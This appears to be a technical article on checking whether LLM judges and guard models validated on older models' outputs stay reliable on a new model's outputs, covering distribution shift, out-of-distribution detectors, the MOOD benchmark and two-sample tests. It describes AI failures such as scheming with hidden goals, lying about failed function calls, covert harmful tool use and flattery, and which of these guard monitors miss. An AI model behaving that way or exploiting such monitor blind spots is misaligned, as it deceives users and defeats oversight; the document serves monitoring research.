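# Checking whether a new model's outputs resemble the data a classifier was validated on

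## Why a classifier's validation may not carry over to a new model

Companies and researchers who work with large language models have more text to grade than people can read. For example, Zhang and Coston (2026) had 9,240 responses from 11 models to grade in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* Automated classifiers now do much of this grading. A classifier is any program that gives an output a label or a score. A "judge" is a language model that grades by following written instructions. A "guard model" is a classifier that flags unsafe content, usually so that a system can block it.

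Before relying on a classifier, people measure its error rates on outputs they have graded by hand. When the same classifier then grades a new model's outputs, readers assume those error rates still apply, although they were measured on different text. Labelling all the new outputs by hand would show whether the rates still hold, but it would also make the classifier unnecessary. People therefore look for checks that take less work, most of which compare the new outputs with those used to measure the original error rates.

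### How validation works

To validate a classifier, researchers collect outputs from existing models, have people label each one against a rubric, and count how often the classifier's grades disagree with those labels. These labelled outputs are the reference outputs. Researchers treat the human labels as correct, although people also make mistakes. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which compares 37 language models as judges under five instruction designs, treats human experts as the gold standard and gives cost and time as the reasons for replacing them.

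Two rates matter more than the overall count. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the classifier misses (for example, harmful answers it labels safe), and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Many classifiers produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which outputs are flagged. A higher threshold usually means fewer false positives and more false negatives. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

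Zhang and Coston's study is a useful example because they validated the same judge twice. They asked language models to write code for predictions such as a child's risk of a second referral to a welfare hotline. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8 with a fixed rubric, checked the code and the accompanying explanation. For the older models, one author labelled 252 responses by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was at least 0.8 for all 20 combinations of model provider, subject area and measure they tested. They then added five newer models, and the same author labelled another 171 responses.

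The judge and the author agreed on whether the code followed a correct procedure in 104 of the 105 responses in the main new sample. They agreed on whether the explanation described the code accurately in 102 of 105 (97%). But the judge had labeled every explanation accurate, including the only three that were inaccurate, so its kappa was 0. Three cases are too few to conclude that the judge no longer detects inaccurate explanations. However, the same judge with the same rubric had reached a kappa of 0.84 on this measure for child-welfare responses from the older Claude models, which it could not have done by giving every response the same label.

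### The error rate is an average

Write x for a text and e(x) for the chance that the classifier is wrong about it. Let p(x) be the share of text x among the reference outputs, and q(x) its share among the new ones. Then

error in validation = Σ p(x) · e(x)

error on the new model = Σ q(x) · e(x)

where each sum runs over all texts. Validation measures the first sum. It gives the second only if the mix is the same, or if the differences in the mix happen to cancel out.

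Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of expository answers and 30% of narrative ones. (A difference by genre is plausible, since experiments have found that writing style influences judges.) If 10% of the reference outputs are narrative, the validation error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If 60% of a new model's answers are narrative, the error rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, even though the classifier and its error within each genre are unchanged.

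A shift in outputs can also lower the error rate. A model that writes only exposition would bring it down to 5%, even though its outputs would differ from the reference outputs. If e(x) were the same for every text, changing the mix of texts would not affect the error rate. A difference between old and new outputs is therefore a reason to recheck the classifier, but only some differences are harmful shifts, meaning ones that raise the error rate.

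In this example, we can estimate the new error rate without new labels by weighting the old error rate for each genre by its share of the new answers, which gives 20%. This works because the example is simple, but in practice the estimate may be unreliable. With 200 reference outputs, only 20 would be narratives, and an error rate of 30% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Narratives make up 60% of the new answers, so the estimate of 20% could easily be off by six points. The method also assumes that the new model's narratives are as hard to grade as the old ones. If the new model writes in a form that the reference outputs do not contain, validation provides no value of e(x) for it.

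### Which part of the data changed

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the reference outputs and the one that produces the new outputs. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y). This distribution can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y), and the usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

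**Covariate shift** means that the mix of texts, p(x), changes while the correct label for a given text does not. The storytelling model is an example. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the narrower term sub-population shift for cases like this, where the kinds of text stay the same and only their proportions change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more severe example, in which a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs and then given only cartoons.

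*Shift Happens* notes that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives every possible text its most likely label, and no real grader of prose comes close to that. Even a Bayes-optimal grader would make more errors if the new texts were more ambiguous.

There is evidence that judges become less accurate when the model changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human labels, on answers from four open-weight models. On answers to undisguised harmful requests, the accuracy of the HarmBench classifier, a common judge in research on attacks, ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27-B, in samples where half the answers were harmful. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack. These figures don't describe performance on all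 outputs, because people labelled only answers that a further judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The gap between the two models is more interesting than the accuracies themselves, though the filter may not have worked equally on both.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran a more controlled test. They trained three language models, by three methods each, to judge which of two answers to a question was correct, with both answers from the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics, all nine judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. When the researchers trained judges on the newer answers and tested them on the older ones, eight of the nine also lost accuracy, though generally less. The newer answers may be harder to grade, but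 that alone cannot explain a loss in both directions, so some of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between training and test answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions absent from their training, even when the same models wrote the answers. The text that a judge grades includes the question, so new prompts can take that text outside the validated range even when the answering model is an old one.

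**Label shift** means that the share of each class, p(y), changes while the texts within a class look as before. A new model might give harmful answers far less often, with the few that remain reading just like the old ones. The false negative and false positive rates then stay put, but almost everything that people compute from them moves. Take a classifier that misses 20% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones:

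| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model, 30% harmful | New model, 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 240 | 16 |
| Harmful, missed | 60 | 4 |
| Harmless, flagged | 35 | 49 |
| Overall error | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 25% |
| F1 score | 83 | 38 |

The overall error falls, but three-quarters of the flags are now false. Using the share of flagged outputs as the new model's rate of harm would give 6.5%, when the true rate is 2%. F1, in the last row, is a common measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught.

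In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran nine guard models on responses to attacks and split the results by the model that wrote the response. The HarmBench classifier had an F1 of 100.0 on responses from Qwen and 70.6 on responses from Llama 2, and eight of the nine guard models scored lowest on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues suspect that guard models generalise poorly when their training responses come from a single model. They may be right, but if fewer attacks succeeded on Llama 2 than on the other models, a smaller share of its responses would be harmful, and F1 would drop in the same way even if neither error rate changed.

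Class shares change between model generations. When the prompt described the practical setting and left the target implicit, the judge in Zhang and Coston found a correct procedure in 51–57% of the older models' responses and in 99–100% of the newer models'. Label shift in the strict sense also requires the remaining failures to resemble the old ones, which these percentages don't measure.

**Concept shift** means that the same text should now get a different label. For example, "I ran the tests and they all pass" is honest if the model ran the tests and a lie if it skipped them, but a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell which. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another cause, new knowledge that changes the definition of a label. In the sums above, concept shift changes e(x) itself, while covariate shift changes only the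 weights on e(x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. In pure concept shift, p(x) stays the same, so comparing the texts cannot detect it.

A real new model is likely to bring some of each at once.

### One strange output, or a strange population

An anomaly is a rare item, and it may well come from the old distribution. If one reference answer in a thousand is in Latin, a Latin answer from the new model is unusual but still within the validated range, though barely, because the classifier was tested on very few Latin answers. An out-of-distribution item comes from a process that did not produce the reference outputs. Authors use these terms in conflicting ways. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a rare item from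 the old distribution an outlier and reserves "anomaly" for something like a zebra among horses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, bring five related problems into one framework, partly because the small differences between them confuse practitioners.

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much a single output differs from the reference outputs. It may give the Latin answer and the zebra the same high score, and one output is often not enough to tell which kind it is. Being unfamiliar is also different from being misclassified. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes detecting foreign inputs from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong predictions on familiar ones. In the storytelling example, 5% of the expository answers get a wrong label, though they may be entirely familiar.

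A batch of outputs can differ from the reference data even when no single output looks unusual. One in ten reference outputs was a story, so a single story from the new model is not odd. But 50 of the new model's answers will include about 30 stories, which clearly sets the batch apart from the old mix, where 50 answers would include about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2. A batch can also look normal overall while containing a few unusual outputs. Three answers in a private shorthand among ten thousand ordinary ones will hardly move any average, yet those three may be the ones the classifier cannot classify correctly.

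Either kind of verdict requires a measure of how similar two texts are. The usual measure is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them. If the embeddings capture an answer's topic but little of its style, the distances will stay small when answers change from exposition to narrative on the same topics, even though the classifier's error rate can rise from 7.5% to 20%.

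### Four ways to check

One view is that a detector should score every new output and people should distrust the classifier's label wherever the score is too high. Another is that an error rate describes a population, so people should compare all the new outputs with all the reference outputs in a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets plausibly come from the same distribution. A third approach skips resemblance and estimates the classifier's accuracy on the new outputs directly, using unlabelled data such as the classifier's own confidence scores. A fourth view is that nothing replaces labels, so people should grade a sample of the new outputs by hand, as Zhang and Coston did. One objection to detectors is that their scores reflect how a text registers in a network's features or confidence, not whether the text comes from a new distribution or whether the classifier is wrong about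 it.

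## The case for flagging unfamiliar outputs one at a time

The main argument for running an out-of-distribution detector beside a classifier is that nobody can collect labelled examples of a failure that nobody has seen yet. The classifier estimates whether an output is bad, while the detector measures only how unfamiliar it is and so needs no examples of bad outputs. A person then reviews the most unfamiliar outputs.

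Suppose the reference outputs in the storytelling example had contained no stories. Validation would then give an error rate of 5%, but the true rate on the new model's answers is 20%. If a detector flagged every story and nothing else, and reviewers labeled the stories correctly, the classifier would handle only the expository answers and the error rate over all answers would fall to 0.4 × 5% = 2%. Reviewers would have to read 60% of the answers, which is a lot, but they would know which ones to read, and nobody would have had to predict that the new model would write stories.

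Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic case in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. In a guard model's training data, an assistant calls functions, such as one that adds a task to a to-do list. The calls always succeed, and every conversation is labelled safe. Later, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that function calls are safe, so it passes the lie. A detector might flag this conversation because no training conversation contains a failed call. Feng and colleagues accept that most oddities are harmless, but argue that developers can add the harmless ones to the reference data after review, so that the detector stops flagging them.

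Every detector consists of a score and a threshold. People usually set the threshold on held-out reference outputs, for example so that only 1% of them score above it. Different scores measure different things, and critics dispute whether any of them measures what users want to know.

### Scores from the classifier's own output

The cheapest scores reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. A neural classifier gives each class k a raw score f_k(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

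p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class for a given input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed using it to detect unfamiliar inputs in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier tends to be less confident on such inputs, so a low maximum is a warning.

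Softmax discards some information, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of (8, 6) and (2, 0) both give a maximum probability of 0.88. The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The first output has an energy of −8.1 and the second has an energy of −2.1. Higher energy counts as less familiar, so the second output looks stranger. Its logits are low for both classes, as they should be for text that resembles neither.

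The softmax score is especially weak when the classifier has only two classes, as many guard models do. The score is the larger of the two probabilities, so it is fully determined by the probability that the output is unsafe. It can flag outputs near 50%, but any output that the guard model confidently labels safe will look familiar. A second check most needs to catch the unsafe outputs among these.

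Few tests of these scores use text written by chatbots. One exception is *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), in which Abbas, Azmat and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of prompts and responses from one category of harm, then tested it on mathematics problems, programming problems, and pairs from other categories of harm. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pairs, the softmax score missed about 90% or more of the unfamiliar items in each of the four test sets. The energy score missed 47% of the mathematics and 35% of the code, but about 93% of the pairs from other categories of harm, which are what someone checking a harm classifier would worry about.

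Abbas and colleagues did better by having a language model write artificial outliers and training the classifier to recognise them as a third class. The classifier missed none of the mathematics or code, and missed 56% of the items in one set of other harms and 66% in the other. However, someone has to decide what kind of outliers the language model should write, so the original argument, that nobody has to predict the failure, only partly applies.

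### Distance from the reference outputs

Other scores start from a text's embedding, or from the classifier's internal activations, which serve the same purpose. Call this list of numbers z. The simplest measure of strangeness is the straight-line distance from z to the average reference output, but reference outputs vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

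D(x) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them, and taking the square root.

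Take embeddings with only two coordinates, a mean of (0, 0), and variances of 4 and 0.25. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

| New output | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | √(16 / 4) = 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | √(4 / 0.25) = 4 |

The second output is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance but more unusual, because reference outputs often fall two units from the mean along the first coordinate and almost never do along the second. If the first coordinate measured length and the second formality, a detector that accounts for this difference in spread would accept long answers and flag a small change in formality.

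This distance treats the reference outputs as a single cluster. If half of them are essays and half are code, forming two separate clusters, an output halfway between the two lies at the mean and gets a distance near zero, although nothing like it occurs in the reference data. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring the distance from z to the k-th closest reference embedding, so an output in the empty space between clusters gets a high score. With k = 1, a single stray reference output can make any output near it look familiar, so people often choose a larger k. However, the detector has to store the reference embeddings and search them for each new output.

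Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, compared the two distances on text embeddings, using safe chatbot instructions as reference data. On six collections of toxic text, mostly from social media and online comments, the nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.63 to 0.73, or slightly below. On six collections of harmful and adversarial prompts, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.22 and 0.54. A value well below 0.5 means the detector scored the harmful prompts as more typical than the safe ones. This may be because many harmful requests are short and plainly worded, which puts them near the centre of the reference data.

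### Perplexity and disagreement

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how improbable a whole text is:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) ]

where n is the number of tokens and w_i is the i-th one. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. To build a detector, people fine-tune a language model on the reference outputs and then compute the perplexity of each new output, with high values counting as unfamiliar.

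Perplexity averages over tokens, so a few strange ones barely affect it. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering the probability of five tokens to 0.001 raises the perplexity only to 2.3, while lowering the probability of half the tokens to 0.1 raises it to 4.5. A flattering tone throughout an answer is therefore much easier to detect with perplexity than one false sentence about a failed function call. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern when they looked at perplexity token by token.

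Perplexity is also high for text that is inherently hard to predict, such as lists of names or serial numbers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, instead divide the text's probability under the original pretrained model by its probability under the version fine-tuned on the reference data. A serial number is improbable under both models, so much of its effect cancels. The ratio is high when fine-tuning made the text less probable, which suggests that the text is unlike the reference data. Ganguly and colleagues object that running two models takes a lot of compute and that the method assumes the pretrained model covers every kind of anomaly.

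The last common score uses several classifiers trained on the same data with different random choices. The classifiers should agree on familiar inputs, where the data determine the answer, and may disagree elsewhere. Some versions measure the spread of the classifiers' scores. Feng and colleagues instead took the maximum over five guard models, so one high score is enough to flag an output. Taking the maximum doesn't correct a mistake that all five models make.

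The best score depends on what changed. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish a background shift, such as a change of style or genre, from a semantic shift, where the text belongs to a class the classifier has not seen. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, scores based on the probability of the text, such as perplexity, were better at detecting background shifts, while scores based on the classifier's confidence were better at detecting semantic shifts. Both kinds of score generally failed on challenge datasets, which people build to make classifiers fail.

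A new language model's answers to the same prompts would probably differ mostly in style, such as tone, length and format. Perplexity is the better detector of such differences, though they may not make the classifier less accurate. If the model also fails in new ways, a detector tuned to style may rank those failures as less unfamiliar than answers that only use more bullet points.

### The MOOD benchmark

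The most direct evidence that detectors help a classifier comes from Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure missing from it. Any benchmark of new failures would also go out of date once developers trained on it. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow dataset and tested them on failures left out of that dataset.

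The training set contains 85,164 conversations. Its prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to a chatbot. A language model wrote the responses under instructions that set how harmful they should be, and another model then judged how harmful they were. A separate set of 533,620 general instruction-following examples was also available for training. Seven test sets contain the omitted failures:

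- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training
- lying about functions that failed or did not exist
- using functions for harmful purposes without telling the user
- writing insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's visible reasoning contains a hidden harmful goal
- extreme flattery
- subtly steering the user into harmful behaviour, which the researchers call "controlling"

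In the first four sets, the prompts are unlike those in training. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are new in kind. To check that the failures were absent from training, the researchers had a language model look for each one in samples of the data. It found the relevant property in 93–100% of the test conversations and in less than 8% of the training conversations, usually far less. The researchers attributed most of the matches in the training conversations to mistakes by the checking model.

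Each threshold was set so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations exceeded it. There were 2,160 such conversations, so each threshold depends on roughly the 22 highest scores. The measure of success is recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags (one minus the false negative rate).

Combining a guard model with a detector requires some care, since their scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances in this experiment typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard models' logits were much smaller. The researchers used a weighted sum:

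S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The chosen λ was the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so tuning never used the failures the system was supposed to discover. When the system used both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, S_OOD was the average of the two after normalisation.

Adding the two scores is different from flagging an output when either score is high, because a low guard score can cancel out a large distance. Suppose λ, the weight on distance, is 0.1 and the threshold is 3. A conversation with a distance of 60 and a guard score of −1 gets −1 + 6 = 5 and is flagged. If the guard score is −6 instead, the total is 0 and the conversation passes. The lower the score the guard model mistakenly gives a harmful conversation, the larger the distance needed to flag it.

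These are the results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google with 9 billion parameters:

| Recall at 1% false positives | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about functions | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
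| Hidden function use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The main result is that average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall rises from 31% to 39%, and the jailbreaks account for more than two-fifths of that gain. On the three sets where only the responses are unfamiliar, which come closest to a new model answering old prompts, it rises from 57% to 67%. The detectors barely helped with insecure code or with either kind of deception about functions, including the kind that Feng and colleagues use to explain why detectors should work. Some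 failures may therefore not register as unusual with these detectors.

The ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single model, with an average recall of 37.1%. The five models' outputs were highly correlated, so there was little disagreement to detect. This may be because all five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data.

How impressive is a gain of seven points? One comparison is with simply lowering the guard model's threshold. When the researchers allowed 2% false positives instead of 1%, the guard model alone reached 44.1%, nearly as much as it gained from both detectors. On familiar traffic, then, the detectors were worth about as much as a doubling of the false positive rate. At a stricter 0.5%, both detectors together added less than two points. At 2%, the Mahalanobis distance alone added twelve. (The appendix with these figures gives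 44.8% for the two detectors at 1%, slightly below the 45.7% in the main results.)

With both detectors, a guard model built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 36.7% recall, while one built on the 32-billion-parameter version reached 36.0% without detectors. Feng and colleagues conclude that adding detectors can help more than a twentyfold increase in size. The Gemma results don't support so strong a claim. The 2-billion-parameter version reached 34.8% with both detectors, which is less than the 9-billion version reached without them. For the 27-billion version, adding both detectors raised recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, though adding the Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. The researchers suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model.

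They also tried training the guard model on more kinds of failure instead of adding detectors. For each test set, they added the other six to the training data. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, far above what the detectors achieved. On jailbreaks, flattery and controlling, the guard model with more varied training did slightly worse than the original one with both detectors. On average, the extra data helped more than the detectors, partly because some test sets are similar, and training on either kind of function deception helps with the other. Labelled examples of varied failures seem worth having when available, and the case for detectors concerns the failures that the guard model still misses after training on them.

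With the Mahalanobis distance, average recall was 44.8% when the researchers took the final token's activations from the guard model itself. It fell to 39.4%, hardly better than with no detector, when they took them from the pretrained model before guard training. Ganguly and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's activations work better, citing research in which fine-tuning broke up the clusters that make unfamiliar text stand out. Both could be right about their own settings. A guard model's activations mainly separate safe from unsafe text, which is useful if the new outputs are unsafe in a new way, but perhaps less so if they are new in some other way.

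A plot of the activations fits this account. The familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the flattering and controlling ones lay near it. The function deceptions and insecure code lay farther away. Adding the Mahalanobis distance increased recall proportionally more for these two groups, though their recall had been close to zero.

### What the detectors flag by mistake

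The 1% false positive rate in MOOD applies to safe conversations that resemble the training data. Feng and colleagues also tested harmless text unlike the training data by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the system flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%.

They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data from which the detector computes its mean and covariance. The false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. This supports their claim that developers can stop the detector from flagging harmless oddities with little effort. Swahili is a favourable case, though, because all the false alarms had one obvious cause and 20 examples were enough to represent it. A new model might differ from the old ones in many small ways at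 once, and then a reviewer would have no single kind of example to add.

The fix also makes the system rely much more on the guard model to catch harmful Swahili conversations, because Swahili now counts as familiar. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili, so nobody knows whether the guard model can do this. A guard model that never flagged Swahili would have the same perfect record on harmless Swahili. Before adding an unfamiliar kind of text to the reference data, people would need to check that the classifier grades both good and bad examples of it correctly, which takes more labeled data than 20 harmless conversations.

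Another detector in the study produced far fewer false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to follow instructions, then prompted it to rate its own uncertainty about whether a conversation was acceptable. Adding this rating to the guard model raised average recall to 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But the method was unreliable across models, and with the smallest Qwen model it lowered recall from 29.3% to 28.3%.

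MOOD's test sets vary the kind of failure but do not separately vary the model that wrote the text, so none tests how a classifier handles a new model that gives ordinary answers, good and bad, in its own style. The Swahili set comes closest because it changes the form of the text but not the content, though a change of language is far larger than most differences between models.

A detector is most useful when only a few of a new model's outputs differ from the old ones. If it flags 1% of 10,000 new outputs, people have 100 to read. If the new model's style triggers it as often as Swahili did, they have about 9,800, and labelling a random sample would have taken much less effort.

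### Learning only what safe text looks like

Ganguly and colleagues go further and drop the classifier. Their system, T3, learns only from safe text and flags any text that differs enough from it as a potential threat. They argue that attackers can keep inventing new kinds of harm, while safe use occupies a fairly stable region of the embedding space.

T3 embeds each text with three different encoders. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. It draws a similar ball around each new text, reaching the k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts. Ganguly and colleagues then compute four quantities:

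- **Precision:** whether the new text lies inside any reference text's ball.
- **Density:** how many reference balls contain it, scaled by the number of reference texts and by k.
- **Recall:** the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball (a different use of the word from the recall in MOOD).
- **Coverage:** whether the new text's ball contains any reference text at all.

With three encoders, this gives twelve numbers for each text. T3 fits a statistical model to the numbers from safe texts and gives a new text a high score if its numbers are improbable under that model.

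T3 performed very well on toxic text. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts at a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive ones. The comparable figure was 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model described in the paper as "the best baseline", but 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, which is still far higher than T3's. Some of this gap may come from genre. The safe texts were instructions to chatbots and the offensive ones were posts, so a detector could separate them without recognising offence.

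T3 performs worse when the safe and harmful texts are more alike. On OR-Bench, where both are prompts and the safe ones look harmful, the better version of T3 flagged 22% of the safe prompts, compared with 15% for Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. On XSTest, a collection of tricky prompts, T3 flagged more than 80%. T3 can still detect some harmful prompts that look innocent. It separated 46 jailbreak prompts disguised as study questions from ordinary safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98.

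T3's score for an output also depends partly on the other new texts in the batch, through recall and coverage, which account for most of the system's accuracy. When set to catch 95% of harmful texts on four benchmarks, T3 flagged 21–35% of safe texts using only precision and density, but less than 4% using only recall and coverage.

The benchmarks tested T3 on up to 10,000 harmful texts at a time, so their results may overstate how well it would catch one bad answer in an otherwise normal batch. When a harmful text arrives with thousands of similar ones, its nearest neighbours among the new texts are close, so the ball around it is small and contains few or no reference texts. When the same text arrives alone among safe ones, the ball must be large enough to reach them. It will then contain about as many reference texts as the ball around an ordinary safe text, so recall and coverage will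 look normal.

Nearly all these tests used prompts or online comments. In the one accuracy test on chatbot responses, Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses in HH-RLHF as the safe set and the rejected ones as the harmful set. Every method they tried, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. They point out that the preferred responses contain a lot of toxic material and that the two responses in a pair are often almost identical. A rejected response also only had to be worse than its alternative, so many are probably harmless. The test was therefore harsh, but T3 still has no positive result on outputs. The researchers also built T3 into software that checks responses as a model generates them, but they measured only speed there. T3 added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

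Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, argues that detectors should analyse the response together with the prompt. A disguised request may look harmless until one sees the model's reply. PROOD uses synthetic data to learn the categories it should recognise, and can sort conversations into several classes. Tint reports higher F1 scores than earlier methods on three benchmarks, and the largest improvement was from 0.871 to 0.934.

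That is evidence that responses contain useful information, but it does not show how well the method works on a new model. At least two of the benchmarks, OR-Bench and AdvBench, are collections of prompts, and the task is to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, with the response as an additional clue. To test whether PROOD could help keep a classifier's validation reliable, someone would need to keep the prompts fixed, change the model that answers them, and count how many of the classifier's new errors are in conversations PROOD flags.

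## The case for comparing the new outputs with the old as a whole

An error rate describes a whole population of outputs, so some people check whether it still applies with a two-sample test, which compares all the new outputs with all the reference outputs. The test doesn't assess individual outputs, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which ones to read, but it can pick up changes too small for a detector that examines outputs one at a time.

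Suppose a new model's answers are longer than the old ones by a fifth of a standard deviation. Length then barely helps to tell which model wrote a single answer (AUROC 0.56). But with 1,000 answers from each model, the gap between the average lengths is about 4.5 standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. The new model may also hedge a little more and use slightly fewer lists. A test that compares the two sets of answers as a whole can combine all these differences, even if none of them makes an individual answer look strange.

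People can also set the false alarm rate in advance. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. If people conclude that the distributions differ only when the p-value is below 5%, they will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however many outputs are in the batch. A detector, by contrast, raises more false alarms as the batch grows.

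A test responds to any difference between the two sets, including a difference in the prompts. If the reference outputs answer homework questions and the new ones answer medical questions, the test will probably detect a difference even if the same model wrote both. To find differences between the models themselves, people need to give both models the same prompts with the same sampling settings. If they also plan to use the classifier on new prompts, they need a separate comparison for those, since judges can lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions too.

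### How the tests work

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers, such as a classifier's scores. Write F_old(s) for the share of reference outputs that score s or less, and F_new(s) for the same share among the new outputs. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

If 60% of the reference outputs and 45% of the new ones score 0.2 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other score, then D is 0.15. With 200 outputs in each set, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 0.136, so the test rejects. With 100 in each set, the threshold is about 0.19, so the same gap is not significant. A classifier with K classes gives K scores per output, so people run K tests and reject if any p-value is below α/K, where α is the overall false alarm rate they want. This Bonferroni correction makes up for the extra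 chances of a false alarm.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts, or their embeddings. It requires a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that gives any two texts a similarity. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new)

where the first two averages run over pairs of different texts from the same set. If both sets come from one distribution, an old text is on average as similar to a new text as to another old one, and the terms cancel apart from noise. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among the old texts, 0.34 among the new ones and 0.27 across the two sets. The result is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.54 = 0.10.

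To find out whether 0.10 is large, people usually run a permutation test. They pool all the texts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic. They repeat this 1,000 times to see what values arise by chance. If 12 of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.012.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can detect any difference in principle, but long answers almost never repeat word for word, so on a realistic sample nearly every similarity is 0 and the test has too little information to detect a difference. A kernel that compares only length needs far fewer texts but cannot detect a change of tone. For embeddings z and z′, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/σ), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the embeddings move apart, at a rate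 set by the constant σ.

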